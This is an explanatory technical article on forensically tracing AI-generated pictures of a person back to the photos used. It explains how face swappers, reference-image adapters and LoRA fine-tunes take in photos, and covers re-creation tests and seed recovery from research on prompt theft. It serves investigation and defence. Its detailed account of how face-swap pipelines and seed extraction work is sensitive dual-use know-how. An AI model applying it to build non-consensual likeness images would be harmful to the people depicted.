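# Tracing AI-Generated Pictures of a Person Back to the Photos Used

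## How a person's photos enter a generated picture

Image-generation software can put a real person's face into a generated picture. To do so, it needs some record of what the person looks like, which usually comes from photographs, such as a single portrait from a social media profile or a folder of holiday snaps. Tracing a generated picture means working backwards to those photographs, or to the collection used to train a model. How far an investigator can get depends a good deal on what information the software took from the photos.

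Three kinds of tool are in common use. A face swap replaces the face in an existing photo. A reference-image generator takes a photo of a person and a written prompt, then draws that person in a new scene. A fine-tuned model is an image generator trained further on photos of one person, often through a small add-on file called a LoRA.

A face swap replaces the face in one photo, the base photo, with the face from another, the identity photo. The base photo still supplies the body, pose and scene. Research papers mostly call the two images "source" and "target", but the meanings vary. *IDRetracor* (Cheng, Ai and colleagues, 2024) calls the identity photo the source and the base photo the target. *FACETRACER* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reverses the terms. It deals with fraud by video call, where the "source" is the fraudster in front of the camera and the "target" is the boss or relative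 whom the fraudster impersonates. Both systems try to recover the face that the swap removed from the base photo, which belongs to the target in *IDRetracor* and the source in *FACETRACER*.

### Face swaps

Many face-swapping tools need only one identity photo and no training by the user. One example is InSwapper, a model from the company InsightFace. *ALADDIN* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used, though nobody outside the company knows how InsightFace trained it. On its sales page, *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing*, InsightFace calls it the de facto standard for open-source swapping.

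In the detection step, a small network finds the face in each photo and marks a few landmarks, commonly the two eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. In the alignment step, the program rotates, scales and shifts the face until the landmarks sit at standard positions, then crops it. Face-recognition networks typically take crops of only 112 × 112 pixels, while InSwapper uses 128 × 128 and *FaceShifter* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019) uses 256 × 256.

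From here the two photos part ways. The identity photo's crop goes into a face-recognition network, which turns it into an identity embedding, a list of numbers that represents who is in the picture. Researchers train such networks to sort photos by person across a very large number of people. Training methods such as ArcFace also demand a margin between one person and the next, so that photos of the same person end up close together and photos of different people far apart. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

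cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a study of how text-to-image models memorise people, uses an ArcFace network that outputs 512 numbers and rescales each list to length 1, which reduces the formula to the sum u · v.

The network computes a person's embedding from one particular photo, and another photo of the same person gives somewhat different numbers. When Zhang and colleagues compared video frames of one person in different poses and expressions, the similarity was about 0.8. That figure alone doesn't show whether the differences are enough to single out a photo. The numbers also depend on the network. Shchekotov and colleagues scored the outputs of one swapping method, REFace, against its identity photos and got 0.64 with the network that REFace's developers had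 trained it against, but 0.41 and 0.39 with two others. InSwapper works properly only with embeddings from one specific ArcFace model, according to the usage notes in InsightFace's *in swapper*.

Decoding produces the new face. According to the open re-implementation *ReSwapper*, InSwapper's network takes in the aligned face from the base photo, as 3 × 128 × 128 colour values, and one vector of 512 numbers. That vector is the identity embedding, multiplied by a fixed matrix and then rescaled to length 1. The base photo therefore contributes 49,152 numbers to this step, and the identity photo contributes 512.

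InsightFace has not published how the generator combines them. Li and colleagues did publish FaceShifter's design, which gives a good idea of the general approach. One network converts the base photo into eight layers of feature maps, which keep track of where things are: pose, expression, lighting, background. At each layer the generator computes one set of activations, A, from those maps and another, I, from the identity embedding. It then mixes them:

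h = (1 − M) ⊗ A + M ⊗ I

M is a mask of values between 0 and 1, and ⊗ means multiplication position by position. The identity embedding mostly determines the result where M is close to 1, typically around the eyes and mouth, and the base photo mostly determines it where M is close to 0. During training, a penalty of 1 − cos(output embedding, identity-photo embedding) pushes the finished face's embedding towards that of the identity photo. Most swapping methods use a variant of this penalty.

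To blend the new face into the base photo, the program reverses the alignment and pastes the crop into place. DeepFaceLab, a more elaborate pipeline (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), also matches the skin colour to the surrounding picture, smooths the join by Poisson blending (a method that adjusts colour gradients across the seam) and runs a network that sharpens the result.

An InSwapper-type swapper reduces the identity photo to an embedding of exactly 512 numbers. The photo's background, clothing and file data can affect the result only through this embedding. Some of the background and lighting can influence the embedding, which is why Shchekotov and colleagues mask the identity photo before encoding it. Almost everything else in the picture comes from the base photo. The swapper uses no prompt and no random element, so the same two files and the same software version should give the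 same output every time, although later resizing or recompression by a website will change it.

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), sorts face-swapping methods into five families by their underlying model: 3D face models, autoencoders, generative adversarial networks, the StyleGAN generator and diffusion models. Some StyleGAN methods transfer much more than an embedding from the source photo. E4S, for instance, encodes the shape and texture of each facial region separately and transfers both.

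Autoencoder programs, including the original DeepFakes software and DeepFaceLab, learn each face from many images instead of using a single identity photo. The user collects images of both people, usually video frames, and trains one shared encoder with a separate decoder for each person. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of the base person and decodes it with the other person's decoder. The whole collection shapes the weights that produce the face, so for tracing purposes such a swap is more like the fine-tuned models below than like InSwapper.

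### Reference-image generators

These tools are built on a text-to-image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over a number of steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise. The model receives the prompt as a series of tokens, each one a vector. Through a mechanism called cross-attention, it computes at each step how much each token contributes to each region of the unfinished picture.

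Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, added a parallel channel for a photo. They pass the photo through CLIP, a network that other researchers had trained to match images with captions, and a small extra network converts CLIP's output into four tokens. The model handles these separately from the text and adds the two results:

Z = Attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + λ · Attention(Q, K_image, V_image)

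Q comes from the unfinished picture, K and V come from the tokens, and λ sets how strongly the photo affects the result. Ye and colleagues trained only the parts added to the base model, about 22 million parameters, so the same adapter also works on other models derived from that base.

CLIP does not capture faces precisely. Its features mostly capture broad properties such as composition, style and colour, as Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *InstantID*. InstantID therefore feeds an identity embedding from a face-recognition network into the image channel. A second network, IdentityNet, receives the same embedding and five facial keypoints, which roughly fix where the face goes. Wang and colleagues deliberately used only five keypoints because a denser map would have dictated details such as face shape and whether the mouth is closed.

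*PuLID* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of encoder. It combines face-recognition features with CLIP's summary of the image to make five "global" tokens, then makes five "local" tokens from CLIP's intermediate layers, which hold finer detail. Guo and colleagues also report that developers usually trained earlier adapters by cropping the face from a picture and having the model reconstruct that picture. This matters for tracing because the model learns to use anything in the crop that reduces its error, including information unrelated to identity. PuLID's training counteracts this by comparing generation with and without the photo and penalising unrelated changes. The one-step face swapper of Shchekotov and colleagues later used PuLID's encoder to process the identity photo, so more than a face-recognition embedding can reach its output.

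Some newer systems go further and pass on parts of the photo itself. *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) pastes the reference face onto a blank canvas at the spot where it should appear. The base model's image encoder compresses the canvas into tokens, and the system keeps only those that cover the face. An ArcFace embedding then adjusts how the model processes them. These tokens can hold the expression, lighting and skin detail of one particular shot, so during development the model tended to copy the reference face straight into the picture. To discourage this, Yuan blurred and recoloured the pasted faces in training and, in up to half of cases, substituted another photo of the same person. That reduces the copying, but the model still receives the face tokens whenever someone uses the system. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate branch for hairstyle, body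 proportions and clothing, so a jacket or a haircut can also pass from the photo to the picture.

A generated face depends on several things besides the photo. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (Zheng, 2026) tested InfiniteYou, an adapter that feeds an ArcFace embedding into the FLUX image model, and measured how similar the generated face was to the reference. With a prompt asking for anime style, similarity after 28 steps was 0.589 with the adapter at full strength and 0.081 at quarter strength. Similarity also changed with the number of steps, rising from 0.505 after four to 0.615 after eight, then falling slightly while the picture kept getting sharper until the end. In a separate test with more ordinary prompts, replacing the base model with a faster four-step version raised average similarity from 0.587 to 0.615 with the adapter unchanged. An investigator who has the right photo but the wrong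 settings may therefore get a rather different face, and will almost certainly get a different picture if the seed is unknown.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning uses the photos before any picture is generated. Someone gathers several photos of a person, called the fine-tuning set, and continues training an image model on them, which takes tens of minutes per person according to Guo and colleagues. The model can then draw the person from a text prompt, with no photo as input.

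DreamBooth, the best-known method, links the person to a rare word with little meaning of its own, such as "sks", so a caption might read "a photo of sks person". At each of many training steps, the program adds a random amount of noise to a photo from the set, has the model predict the noise given the caption, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The original version changes the weights of the main network, so the user ends up with a large new model for every person.

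LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the result much smaller. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains only a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is a small number. A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix holds 9 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 96,000, about 1 percent as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before, and every later change comes from the training photos and their captions. The user can share B and A as a small file, which other people can load on top of the same base model at whatever strength they like. A LoRA need not be about one person. The ALADDIN face swapper, for example, consists partly of LoRA weights that its developers trained on 4.1 million images of 540,000 people.

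During LoRA training, each photo contributes many small adjustments to the weights. These add up with the adjustments from every other photo in the set, and the file doesn't record which came from which photo. The captions, the rank and the length of training all affect the sum. The base model, prompt, seed and LoRA strength also shape each generated picture. A picture from a LoRA may therefore draw on every photo in the set without having an identity photo in the way a face swap does.

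In practice, people combine these techniques. To make a single face swap, *Face Swap via Diffusion Model* (Wang, 2024) trains a DreamBooth LoRA on the person, feeds in features of the identity photo through an IP-Adapter, and has the model repaint the face region of a base photo.

### What an investigator may hold

Many investigators have only the generated picture, often in a copy that a messaging app has shrunk and recompressed. They can still compute a face embedding from it, search for the base photo, or look for traces that the software left.

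Query access means that the investigator can send inputs to the suspected tool and see its outputs, but not its inner workings. With the weights, the investigator can run the model privately as often as needed, set the seed and inspect every intermediate value. A company's commercial decisions can determine which kind of access is available. Anyone can download InsightFace's InSwapper-128, but the company offers its newer swapping models, Dax and Evi, only through a paid interface. For a fine-tuned model, the weights that matter are those of the LoRA, which may be on a public sharing site or only on its maker's computer.

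If the service that made the picture kept the uploaded photos, prompts and seeds, the investigator may have little left to infer. Without these records, most methods need a candidate set, meaning photos the investigator already holds and can test one by one against the picture or the model.

### How to read an error rate

Most of these tests give each photo a score, and the investigator picks a threshold above which a photo counts as a match. Suppose a test scores nine photos. Four were used to make the picture, and they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The other five were not, and they score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, the test flags three of the four used photos, a true positive rate of 75 percent, and one of the five unused photos, a false positive rate of 20 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but it also lowers the true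 positive rate to 50 percent.

Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds with the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the true case scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.0. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it can overstate how well they work in practice because it gives weight to thresholds that no careful investigator would use. Someone who checks 10,000 innocent photos at a false positive rate of 1 percent will get about 100 false matches. That person needs to know how many true cases the test still catches when the false positive rate is close to zero.

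## What it means to trace a picture to a photo

Counting false matches requires first deciding what it means for a tool to have used a photo. This isn't obvious with generated pictures, because "this picture comes from that photo" can mean several different things, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

### Four claims

Person-level tracing aims to show that a particular person appears in the picture. Photo-level tracing aims to show that the tool used a particular photo. Set-level tracing aims to show that the model was trained on a particular collection of photos. The claim that a particular program or LoRA made the picture is separate from these.

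Researchers use "attribution" for different tasks. *Face Swap Source Attribution*, by Steinebach and Götzinger (2026), is about finding the identity photo. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), a study of synthetic faces, uses "source attribution" to mean identifying the generative model. *DeepfakeGenome*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses "deepfake attribution" in the same sense. Its benchmark has 2 million images and covers 100 ways of forging a face. A high "attribution" score may therefore measure how well a method identifies the generative model, rather than the photos used.

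The person-level claim is true if the face is recognisably that person's, whether or not any particular photo was used. An image model may already have learned a famous face from its general training data. *WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched faces suspiciously well in scenes of three or four people, and attributes this to the model's prior knowledge of people from television series.

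The photo-level claim is true if the tool received that particular photo file as input in the run that made the picture. It can be true even when the person is barely recognisable, as in Zheng's anime portraits at low adapter strength.

For a set-level claim to hold, a model must have been trained on those photos, and that same model must have generated the picture. Someone could establish the first condition by testing a LoRA found on a sharing site and still not know whether that LoRA made the picture. Proof that a particular tool, such as InSwapper-128, made a picture doesn't establish whose photo was used or who supplied it.

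### A counterfactual test

One way to make the photo-level claim precise is to ask whether the picture would have differed had the tool received another photo of the same person. Write the picture as

y = G(x, z)

where G is the tool, x is the identity photo and z is everything else: the base photo, prompt, seed, settings and software version. Now keep z fixed and replace x with x′, another photo of the same person. If G(x′, z) differs from G(x, z), the picture depends on x rather than x′.

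The choice of replacement matters because a photo of a different person would change the face that almost any working tool produces, which only shows that the picture depends on the person. For a fine-tuned model, the corresponding test is to replace the whole fine-tuning set with other photos of the same person and repeat the training. For the tool, the test is to run the same inputs through a different program.

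A tool can use a photo of someone even if the resulting picture doesn't depend on which photo it used. If every photo of a woman produced exactly the same swap, the tool would still have used one of them, but only a record or a witness could show which. Cheng and colleagues make the equivalent point about the base photo. When two base faces produce pixel-identical swaps, nobody can tell from the swap alone which one was used.

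A picture's dependence on a photo isn't enough to trace it in practice either. Let D be a measure of the difference between two pictures. The photo's effect is D(G(x, z), G(x′, z)). An investigator who doesn't know the seed or the settings also has to deal with differences the photo didn't cause, D(G(x, z), G(x, z′)), and recompression adds more. Tracing works if the photo's effect can be distinguished from these other differences.

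Dai and Gifford (2024) apply the same reasoning to training images in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*. They compare what a model generates with what it would have generated from the same noise without one item of training data. With 8,192 handwritten digits in the training set, they could remove an image that closely resembled a generated digit without perceptibly changing the result. Resemblance is a poor guide to what a picture depends on. A generated picture may share a smile and a tilt of the head with a portrait because the prompt specified them, or because the base photo happened to have them.

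### The argument that photo-level tracing is impossible

There is a fairly strong argument that nobody can get from a picture back to a photo:

1. The tool reads the photo only through a compact representation, such as an embedding of 512 numbers.
2. Different photos of one person can give nearly the same representation.
3. The seed, the prompt and later compression change the picture more than the small remaining difference between photos does.

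A perfect face-recognition network would give every photo of a person the same embedding. A face swapper that read only the embedding would then produce the same picture from each photo. That picture would carry the person's identity but no usable sign of the photo, so an investigator could only guess which one was used.

The argument depends on which differences between photos the representation preserves. The representation's compactness alone is weak support, because 512 numbers at the usual 32 bits each take up 16,384 bits, and a 256-bit checksum is enough to tell one file from another.

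Some tools pass more than a compact representation of the face to the generator. Yuan's AnyPhoto passes image tokens from the reference face along with the embedding. Yuan trained several versions and tested them on scenes of three or four people, comparing each generated face with the photo supplied and with a different photo of the same person. An early version, trained only to reconstruct pictures, scored 0.821 against the supplied photo and 0.486 against the other. When the prompt asked for line art, the face still looked like a pasted patch. The finished system, which included measures against copying, scored 0.587 and 0.424, so the gap shrank from 0.335 to 0.163. Developers reduce copying because it makes pictures stiff, but this also weakens the link that an investigator would rely on.

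### What an embedding keeps and loses

Researchers who reconstruct faces from embeddings have produced good evidence on whether photos of one person give nearly the same representation. *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks* (2016) describes how to recover highly recognisable faces from embeddings of only 128 numbers. However, the method took pose and expression from a separate guiding image, so its results don't show whether the embedding held any trace of the pose and expression in the original photo.

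Embeddings do hold such traces. Li, Smith and Huber (2023), in *ID2image*, trained small networks to predict features of a photo from its embedding alone and tested them on 15,000 celebrity photos. From ArcFace embeddings, the kind that InSwapper uses, the networks correctly predicted whether the person was smiling 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent for always guessing the more common answer. They located 68 facial landmarks with an average error of 7.3 percent of the distance between the eyes, compared with 11 percent for guessing the positions from an average face. They also estimated the photo's overall colours somewhat better than guessing the average colours would. ArcFace embeddings gave no advantage in predicting whether the person wore a hat.

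They then used an image generator to rebuild whole photos from the embeddings of another network, VGGFace2. Reconstructions from two photos of the same person differed in lighting, expression and pose, much as the originals did. But the pixels matched poorly. On 84 test photos, the reconstructions scored 0.15 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1, although a separate face-recognition network gave them an average identity similarity of 0.77. The method recovered some of the background's colours but not its objects.

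Identity survives much harsher processing. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) translated embeddings from several recognition networks into the form that a face version of IP-Adapter accepts. For one network, four other recognition systems accepted the generated faces as the right person in an average of 83.7 percent of attempts, at a setting that wrongly accepts 1 percent of strangers. Reconstruction also worked from partial embeddings. But Han and colleagues always used the prompt "front portrait of a person", so that the face would appear at a suitable angle whatever the pose in the original photo. A generator can therefore preserve the person's identity while overriding much of what was particular to the photo. This is also true of face swaps, because the expression comes mainly from the base photo. A smile that an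 investigator can detect from the embedding may not appear in the picture.

The benchmark of Xu and colleagues suggests that the photo-specific part often reaches the output. They gave each generator one photo of a person and a prompt describing a second, real photo of the same person. In the single-person cases, the two photos had an average similarity of only 0.521, so "nearly the same representation" overstates how alike ordinary photos taken on different occasions are. InstantID's pictures scored 0.734 against the supplied photo and 0.464 against the one the prompt described.

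Xu and colleagues express this bias as a copy-paste score. They convert each similarity to an angle, θ = arccos(similarity), and calculate

(θ_gt − θ_gr) / θ_tr

where g is the generated face, r the photo supplied and t the other photo. The score is 1 if the generated face coincides with the supplied photo and −1 if it coincides with the other. InstantID's average similarities correspond to angles of about 42.8 degrees to the supplied photo, 62.4 degrees to the other, and 58.6 degrees between the two photos. That gives (62.4 − 42.8) / 58.6, or roughly 0.33. The reported average over individual cases is 0.337. PuLID scored 0.315 and Xu and colleagues' own model, which they trained to avoid copying, 0.144.

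These numbers are not a test of tracing. A clean portrait may score higher than a face in a busier scene, regardless of which one the tool received, because recognition networks handle clean portraits better. A fair test would compare each output with the photo used and several equally clean photos that the tool never received. It would also report how often the photo used ranked first, which an average doesn't show.

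### When the seed and prompt don't matter

The claim about seeds and prompts doesn't hold for face swappers like InSwapper, which use neither. If the investigator finds the base photo and the right software version, the main remaining unknowns are the identity photo and any later compression or resizing. Steinebach and Götzinger re-created swaps with known candidate photos and identified the correct photo even after JPEG compression and downscaling. Steinebach and Frühwein (2025) report similar results in *Face Swap Forensics*.

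Some face swaps involve randomness. The system in *High-Fidelity Face Swapping with Style Blending* (2023) adds random noise while it builds the face, and diffusion-based swappers usually start from noise. An investigator who has the random seed can often repeat such a run, at least on matching software and hardware.

The claim is much stronger when the seed is unknown, especially for reference-image generators. But the amount of change between seeds doesn't settle the question, because a new seed may alter every pixel of the background and leave the face embedding roughly where it was. An investigator can use a measure that responds mainly to the face, and can run each candidate photo with many seeds to learn what it typically produces. The picture under investigation is still only one random output, and averaging over new runs doesn't remove the chance variation in it.

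The argument that tracing is impossible therefore holds under fairly specific conditions. It is strongest when the tool reads only an embedding, the candidate photos have nearly identical embeddings, and the picture has an unknown seed or is heavily compressed. In other cases, experiments are needed to determine whether tracing works.

### Closed and open candidate sets

Nearly all photo-level methods compare candidates, so their results depend heavily on whether the true photo is among them. In a closed candidate set, the investigator knows that it is. For instance, the investigator might know from a server log that a user uploaded one of six files, but not which one. The investigator then only has to rank the six and choose the one with the best score.

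In an open set, the true photo may be missing, so "none of these" has to be a possible answer. Suppose three candidates score 0.71, 0.64 and 0.60. In a closed set, the investigator would normally pick the photo that scored 0.71. In an open set, the investigator also needs to know how high wrong photos of this person tend to score with this tool. If they often reach 0.75, 0.71 is weak evidence, even though it is the highest of the three scores.

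Most real cases are probably open. A person rarely knows every photo of themselves that exists, since friends, employers and strangers take and post them too. One minute of video at 30 frames per second adds 1,800 candidates. Adding photos to the set lowers the risk of missing the true one, but it also makes it more likely that a photo that wasn't used will score high by chance.

Tool-level tracing has a similar problem with unfamiliar programs. To deal with it, Wang and colleagues average the features of ten sample images from a forgery method, then measure how many of the method's other images this average retrieves. This works because a new tool soon produces many pictures, whereas an unknown identity photo may have been used to make only one.

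### Hard cases

Suppose someone posts a portrait, a fan account crops and reposts it, and a third person feeds the repost into a face swapper. The swapper crops and aligns the face anyway, so the original file would have given almost the same result, while a different portrait of the same person might have given a clearly different one. It therefore makes sense to treat copies of one shot as one photo and make the claim about the shot. An investigator would normally need download or upload records to tell which copy the user had.

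**Two frames of a burst** are separate photos taken a fraction of a second apart. Their embeddings will usually be closer than those of the varied video frames that Zhang and colleagues compared. A deterministic swapper may still turn them into slightly different pictures, but one round of compression could erase the difference. If so, an investigator can claim only that the tool used one of the two.

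**Several reference photos at once.** *AnyID* (2026) describes a video generator that takes one primary reference photo and several auxiliary ones. Each can affect the result to a different degree, and replacing one auxiliary photo may change very little. Testing photos one at a time can therefore miss some that the tool used. Testing combinations soon requires too many tests, since 100 candidates contain 161,700 possible groups of three. *MFIM* (2023) describes a face swapper that can mix several identity photos into a new identity. If those photos show different people, the picture may not recognisably show anyone, even though the tool used all of them.

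**An identity photo that is itself generated.** A user might make a portrait with a LoRA and then feed it into a face swapper. The swapper did use that portrait, although no camera took it. To reach real photos, an investigator must also trace the portrait back to the LoRA and its fine-tuning set, and each step loses information. An open-set search can easily go wrong here, because a folder of the person's real photos doesn't contain the portrait but may contain a similar photo that ranks first.

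When a LoRA is trained on 15 photos of a person, dropping any one of them and retraining with the same seed may barely change the picture, because the other 14 supply the same information about the face. By the counterfactual test, the picture then doesn't depend on any single photo. But replacing all 15 with photos from another decade of the person's life would change it a good deal. Similarly, the votes for a motion that passes 15 to 0 together decide the result, even though it would have passed without any one of them.

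Dai and Gifford found extreme examples of this, which they call unattributable samples. They divided about 60,000 black-and-white digits into 190 groups and generated 3,731 new digits. For 14 of these, removing any one group left every pixel the same. They did not test removing several groups at once. Pictures generally became less dependent on single items as the training sets grew, but this may not mean that a set of only 15 is easy to attribute. Dai and Gifford trained their models from scratch on varied images, whereas a LoRA starts from a model that can already draw faces and is then trained on 15 photos of the same face. Computed influence scores are an attempt to measure how much one photo matters in that setting.

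The tool used all 15 photos, so it is true of each one that "this photo was in the fine-tuning set". The stronger claim that this picture came from one particular photo does not hold. With a LoRA, an accurate claim will often have to be about the whole set.

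## Identifying the photo behind a face swap by re-creating it

A face swap from a tool like InSwapper is easier to trace than a picture made with a LoRA, because the face comes from one identity photo and the tool adds nothing random. An investigator who has the same software and a folder of possible photos can redo the swap with each photo and see which result is closest to the original swap. Two studies from Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute for IT security, use this method.

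Steinebach and Frühwein assume the picture is a face swap and look only for the photo that supplied the face. Steinebach and Götzinger pursue the same question in a follow-up. Both studies report success even after compression and downscaling.

However, the abstracts of the two papers don't give the swapping tool, the number of people and photos, the distance measure, the compression levels or the share of correct identifications. "Reliable" could describe picking the right photo out of five portraits from different years or out of 200 photos from one wedding, which is much harder. The abstracts also don't mention any trial in which the true photo was missing. They do support the more basic claim that something specific to the photo can get through a working face swapper and survive ordinary compression.

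### How re-creation works

The investigator first collects photos of the person whose face appears in the picture, such as social media posts, press photos and video frames. It helps to include photos nobody could have used, such as those taken after the picture first appeared online, to see how closely a face swap made from the wrong photo can match the picture.

The next task is to find the base photo. A swap leaves the background largely alone, so a reverse image search will sometimes turn up the original. It won't always work. Frick, Stein and colleagues describe several shortcomings of these search engines with AI-generated media, in an abstract in IS&T's *MWSF 2025 Program* (2025), the programme of the conference where Steinebach and Frühwein presented their study. (IS&T is the Society for Imaging Science and Technology.)

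If the search fails, the investigator has to estimate the base photo. Software like that of Cheng and colleagues can reconstruct an approximation of the replaced face. The investigator could also use the questioned picture itself as the base photo, since it already has the right pose, expression and lighting. But *Watch Out for the Confusing Faces* (2023) compared swaps with real photos and found that a swapped face combines identity features of both people. A second swap would therefore start from a face that already resembles the person in the candidate photos. This affects every candidate, so they may still rank in the same order, but even the right photo would no longer give an exact match. An investigator would need to test this method on swaps of known origin before relying on it.

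Once the investigator has a base photo, they run the same program on every candidate, with the same settings for blending and sharpening. They then process the results the same way as the questioned picture. If that picture is a JPEG 600 pixels wide, each re-creation should also be a JPEG of that width, at a similar compression level.

There are many ways to compare the results. A simple one is the mean squared difference between pixels:

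dᵢ = (1/n) Σ (yₚ − ŷᵢ,ₚ)²

Here yₚ is the value of pixel p in the questioned picture, ŷᵢ,ₚ is the value of the same pixel in the re-creation from photo i, and n is the number of pixels. It makes sense to count only pixels in the face, because the background is the same in every re-creation and including it shrinks the differences between candidates without changing their ranking.

Finally, the investigator ranks the photos from the smallest distance to the largest. If every input and setting is right and nobody has altered the picture since, the true photo should give a distance of zero or nearly zero. Cheng and colleagues argue similarly that someone who tried every possible image as the base photo would be certain to find one that reproduces the swap pixel for pixel. But the number of possible colour crops of 128 × 128 pixels has more than 118,000 digits, so a practical search has to start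 from photos that somebody has.

### Why the gap matters

Suppose there are five candidate photos of one woman, A to E, and the tool used photo A. The investigator re-creates the swap with each and gets distances of 4.1, 9.8, 10.6, 11.3 and 12.0. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Photo A has the smallest distance, 5.7 below photo B's, while the other four distances are within 2.2 of one another.

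If photo A is removed from the folder, photo B moves up to first place, because some photo always has to come first. But B leads photo C by only 0.8, about the same as the gaps between the remaining photos, so the sensible answer is "none of these".

A large gap can also mislead. Suppose a friend's phone took another photo, A2, half a second after A, and A2 gives a distance of 4.6.

| Photos in the folder | Closest | Second | Gap |
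|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | A, 4.1 | B, 9.8 | 5.7 |
| B to E | B, 9.8 | C, 10.6 | 0.8 |
| A to E, and A2 | A, 4.1 | A2, 4.6 | 0.5 |
| B to E, and A2 | A2, 4.6 | B, 9.8 | 5.2 |

When the folder contains both A and A2, the correct photo, A, ranks first by only 0.5. If A is removed, A2 ranks first by 5.2, even though it is the wrong photo. A wide gap therefore suggests that the tool used the top-ranked photo or one very much like it, so the investigator still has to ask whether other shots from the same moment exist.

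The investigator can also judge the distance itself by making some swaps from known photos, compressing them in the same way, and measuring how close a re-creation with the right photo usually comes. If those distances mostly fall between 3.5 and 4.5, photo B's 9.8 is far too high, whatever its rank, and A2's 4.6 is borderline. Working out how much weight these figures carry as evidence takes further statistical work.

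### Unknown tools and random tools

So far the investigator has known which program made the swap, but in practice several may be plausible. The biometrics research group da/sec in Darmstadt used six to build its 2026 dataset HQSwap: Blendswap, Ghost, Simswap, Uniface, Hyperswap and Inswapper. With 200 candidate photos, six programs and a sharpening step that may be on or off, the investigator would have to make 2,400 re-creations. That is probably manageable, but testing more combinations raises the risk of a chance match.

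Traces in the finished picture can sometimes narrow down which program was used. They help less when a picture has been through several tools, because repeated processing gradually removes the first tool's traces, according to *Modelship Attribution* (2025). Such pictures are also hard to re-create, because the investigator must repeat every step in the right order, and six programs allow 36 two-step sequences.

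Diffusion-based face swappers also use a random seed, which affects the picture they produce. Le, Charrier and colleagues described a system that relights the face, adjusts the skin tone and then makes the swap with REFace, a diffusion model, according to IS&T's *Media Watermarking, Security, and Forensics 2026 Program* (2026). To re-create one of its pictures, an investigator would have to repeat all three stages and, unless the system always uses the same seed, find the seed as well.

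Some swappers change the base face so little that every candidate photo gives nearly the same picture. *DiffSwap++* (2025), in a comparison of several methods, reports that the diffusion-based swapper DiffSwap often makes only superficial changes.

### Reference-image generators

Nobody appears to have published a test of re-creation on reference-image generators, where both the seed and the prompt are usually unknown. The closest evidence comes from research on prompt theft, in which someone tries to work out the secret text prompt used to make a picture.

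In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 prompts and measured how much the picture changed when they replaced one style phrase, such as "oil painting", and when they kept the prompt but changed the seed. The median difference on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, was about 0.4 for a new phrase and 0.7 for a new seed. They didn't test changes of identity photo. But replacing one photo of a person with another of the same person may well change the picture no more than a new style phrase does. If so, an investigator using the wrong seed would mostly be measuring the effect of the seed.

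An approximate reconstruction of the noise isn't enough. Two unrelated noise patterns have a mean squared difference of about 2. Mächtle and colleagues found that the difference between the reconstructed and original noise had to fall to roughly 0.1 before the style phrase mattered more than the error in the noise. When they tried to calculate the noise from the finished picture, they got no closer than 1.0 on average.

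Mächtle and colleagues had much more success searching for the exact seed. The finished picture keeps a faint trace of the noise it started from. Their program, SeedSnitch, converts the picture into the compressed form that the model works in, generates the noise for every possible seed, and picks the seed whose noise is closest. The reference software for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a widely used image model, chooses from only 100,000 seeds. SeedSnitch found the right one in all 1,000 trials, taking about 85 seconds each time. Several other programs generate noise from one of about 4.3 billion seeds. Searching all of those took 140 minutes per picture and worked for about 95 percent of the images they studied from CivitAI, a public sharing site.

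This seed search could be very useful for tracing photos because it needs neither the prompt nor the identity photo. An investigator could find the seed first and then test the candidate photos. The right seed was also easy to distinguish from the runner-up every time. Seeds are easier to tell apart than photos of one person, which resemble each other. Even consecutive seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce noise that is no more alike than the noise from any other two seeds.

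It isn't clear how often this would work in practice. Mächtle and colleagues assumed that the searcher knows the model, its settings and how it generates noise, and they used only text prompts. A face photo fed in through an adapter might weaken the imprint, and cropping the picture would probably misalign it with the noise. Some common set-ups also lack the weakness. In AUTOMATIC1111, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, only the macOS version had it.

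Once the seed is known, the investigator still has to find the prompt. Mächtle and colleagues start with 150 random combinations of style phrases, generate a picture from each, and recombine the combinations whose pictures come closest to the original. They repeat this for 25 rounds, so one search generates up to 3,750 pictures. If the identity photo is also unknown, the investigator would have to run a separate search for each candidate, which means generating up to 375,000 pictures for 100 photos. Because the search can change the prompt, it can also make the wrong photo fit. For example, if the true photo shows a smile and a candidate doesn't, adding "smiling" to the prompt may hide the difference.

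A poor guess at the prompt can also make the re-creation misleading, because the prompt affects how well the generator keeps the face. *From Open Loop to Closed Loop* (2026) reports that complex prompts can reduce the likeness with IP-Adapter, PuLID, PhotoMaker and InstantID. A re-creation made from the right photo but with a simpler prompt may therefore look more like the person than the questioned picture does.

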